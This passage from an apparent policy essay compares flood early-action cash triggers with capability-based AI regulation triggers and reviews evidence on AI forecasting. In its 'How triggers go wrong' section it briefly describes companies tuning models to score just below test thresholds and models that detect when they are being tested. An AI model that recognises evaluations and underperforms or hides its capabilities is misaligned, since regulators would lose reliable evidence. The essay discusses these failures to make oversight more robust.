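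Because this study was not randomised, households with a working account may have differed in ways the economists couldn't see. The comparison group also received no cash, so the results show that the money helped but are weaker evidence on whether its timing did. In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) tested the timing in 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh. They chose at random which villages got cash within days of a flood trigger and which got the same amount a month or more later. In the weeks before the second group was paid, the first group scored 2.4% higher on a measure of diet and reported less depression. After the later payment the two groups looked alike, so the early group had a better few weeks and was no worse off afterwards.

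The gains were modest and did not appear in every evaluation. The Anticipation Hub's *Does cash assistance make a difference before floods?* describes another evaluation in Bangladesh, where households that got early cash did not borrow less than others and were more likely to be unable to work for a long time after the flood.

Triggers would suit AI policy for the same reason they suit floods. Agencies in Bangladesh had decided in advance whose budget would pay and what evidence would be strong enough, so nobody had to argue about either in early July 2020. Politicians who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe may also be able to agree now on what they would do if a model showed a novice how to make a dangerous pathogen.

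The two stages are also worth copying. When a model first passes a dangerous-capability test, a ministry could draft an order, line up independent testers and warn the company, all of which it can easily undo. If the testers then got the same result, the order would take effect within 30 days. Britain can't do this yet because it has no agreed thresholds and no power to stop a release.

The comparison with floods is weakest in the evidence supporting the trigger. Hydrologists measure the river with gauges and have seen many floods of the relevant size, so they can check how often their forecasts are right. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so nobody can say how often any warning sign precedes one. An AI trigger should therefore depend on something officials can observe, such as a test result or an incident. The forecasters' main job is to work out which observations deserve a response.

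### When AI makes the forecasts

Accurate forecasts on ordinary questions are becoming very cheap. According to Alexander, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question, while AI systems now match or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

The best evidence that bots and professional forecasters are roughly equal is a contest in which both forecast the same events. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Individual humans are still slightly ahead, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

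The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a larger benchmark, where several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. That comparison is shakier because, as the institute acknowledges, it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since then. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human score. The company has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts. Its objection is still fair, though it doesn't apply to Wilson's contest.

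In another article, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the company points out that the questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest time horizons. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and include the market's current price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 human and machine forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price. A system could therefore score well by copying the market, but this would not help a minister whose question has no market.

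AI systems are weaker on conditional questions, the kind officials most need answered. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind the top superforecasters. In principle, a machine can get around the inherited slump problem by forecasting hundreds of combinations of circumstances, which would exhaust a human. At least one company is trying this, but no study shows how well it works. The institute is testing the idea on a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

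Human and machine forecasters are both particularly weak at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it has since done so. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A minister who wants to know when a dangerous capability will arrive shouldn't assume that a forecaster's good record on elections or exchange rates carries over to AI.

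When AI can answer a question accurately at low cost, that is a reason to spend more on getting the answer used. If AI raised the accuracy of the minister's study from 75% to 90% at no cost, each extra percentage point of use would be worth 84% more. People would still have to find her threshold, choose the question, explain the answer and get it to her in time. A minister would also find it harder to justify an eighteen-month delay by saying she is waiting for a forecast if AI can produce it in an afternoon.

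Forecasts from AI models make the other motives easier to indulge. An official who wants a comforting number can get one in minutes, however little evidence lies behind it. One who wants to win an argument can word the question ten ways and keep the answer she likes. If the ten answers were as independent as ten separate studies and each were right 75% of the time, she would have a 94% chance of getting at least one false alarm. Answers from one model would be much less independent, but she could also ask other models. A ministry that publishes forecasts made by AI should register the exact question, the model and the number of runs beforehand.

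A machine also offers little protection from blame. Many ministers have defended their decisions by citing a panel's advice, but citing a chatbot's probably won't work as well. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official who spoke at the same Harvard event as Karger, wants forecasting tools to help her up to the point of decision, with a human responsible for what follows. If other officials agree, they will keep using expert panels for legitimacy long after machines can match the panels' accuracy.

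### Other people read the forecasts

The calculation weighing accuracy against use counts only the minister, but a published estimate has other readers. Suppose twenty hospitals, banks and foreign ministries face the same choice as the minister, each with a twentieth as much at stake and a 30% chance of using a published study. Together they add 0.56 to the study's value, as much as raising the minister's chance of using it from 20% to 50%.

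Other readers can also reverse the ranking, because every reader benefits from better accuracy. With them included, improving the study from 75% to 90% accuracy is worth 0.79, more than the 0.56 from winning over the minister. This is a good argument for making forecasts public and accurate, even when the official who commissioned them does not intend to listen.

The argument that a forecast can help readers other than the minister holds only if those readers exist and the estimate suits their choices. A bank may act at a very different level of risk from a minister, and a forecast written around her licensing bill may be useless to a hospital. Forecasters who appeal to the wider public should be able to name some of the organisations they have in mind, because nobody can check whether the general public used a forecast. A year later, they should ask those organisations what they did differently.

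### How triggers go wrong

A company that knows the test behind a trigger can train its model to score just below the limit, or release it in two halves that each pass. Some models can already detect when they are being tested. Alexander complains that even in prediction markets, where much less is at stake, people game the wording that decides which side has won.

In the safeguard example, suppose that when the risk is 5%, the company has a 30% chance of hiding this from a study that would otherwise have revealed it. The study's value then falls from 1.875 to about 0.53. If the chance of hiding it is above about 42%, the minister should drop the trigger and adopt the safeguard at once. Secret tests, several different warning signs and inspectors inside the companies would all make hiding the danger harder, and may be better uses of a forecasting budget than another survey of experts.

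Officials can also set a trigger at the wrong level. A false flood alarm gives a poor family two weeks' food money that it didn't need that month, which does little harm. Christian and colleagues note that inaccurate forecasts could still send aid to the wrong places, which their trial did not test. A false AI alarm could take a valuable medical system off the market, so responses that would do more harm if mistaken need stronger evidence. Triggers will also go out of date as models change, and one left unrevised for three years may catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

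For these reasons the minister should keep some power to overrule a trigger, but she should have to publish her reasons within a few days. Each use of that power lowers f. With the one-year study, she could overrule about four in ten alarms before adopting the safeguard at the start would have been better for the country.
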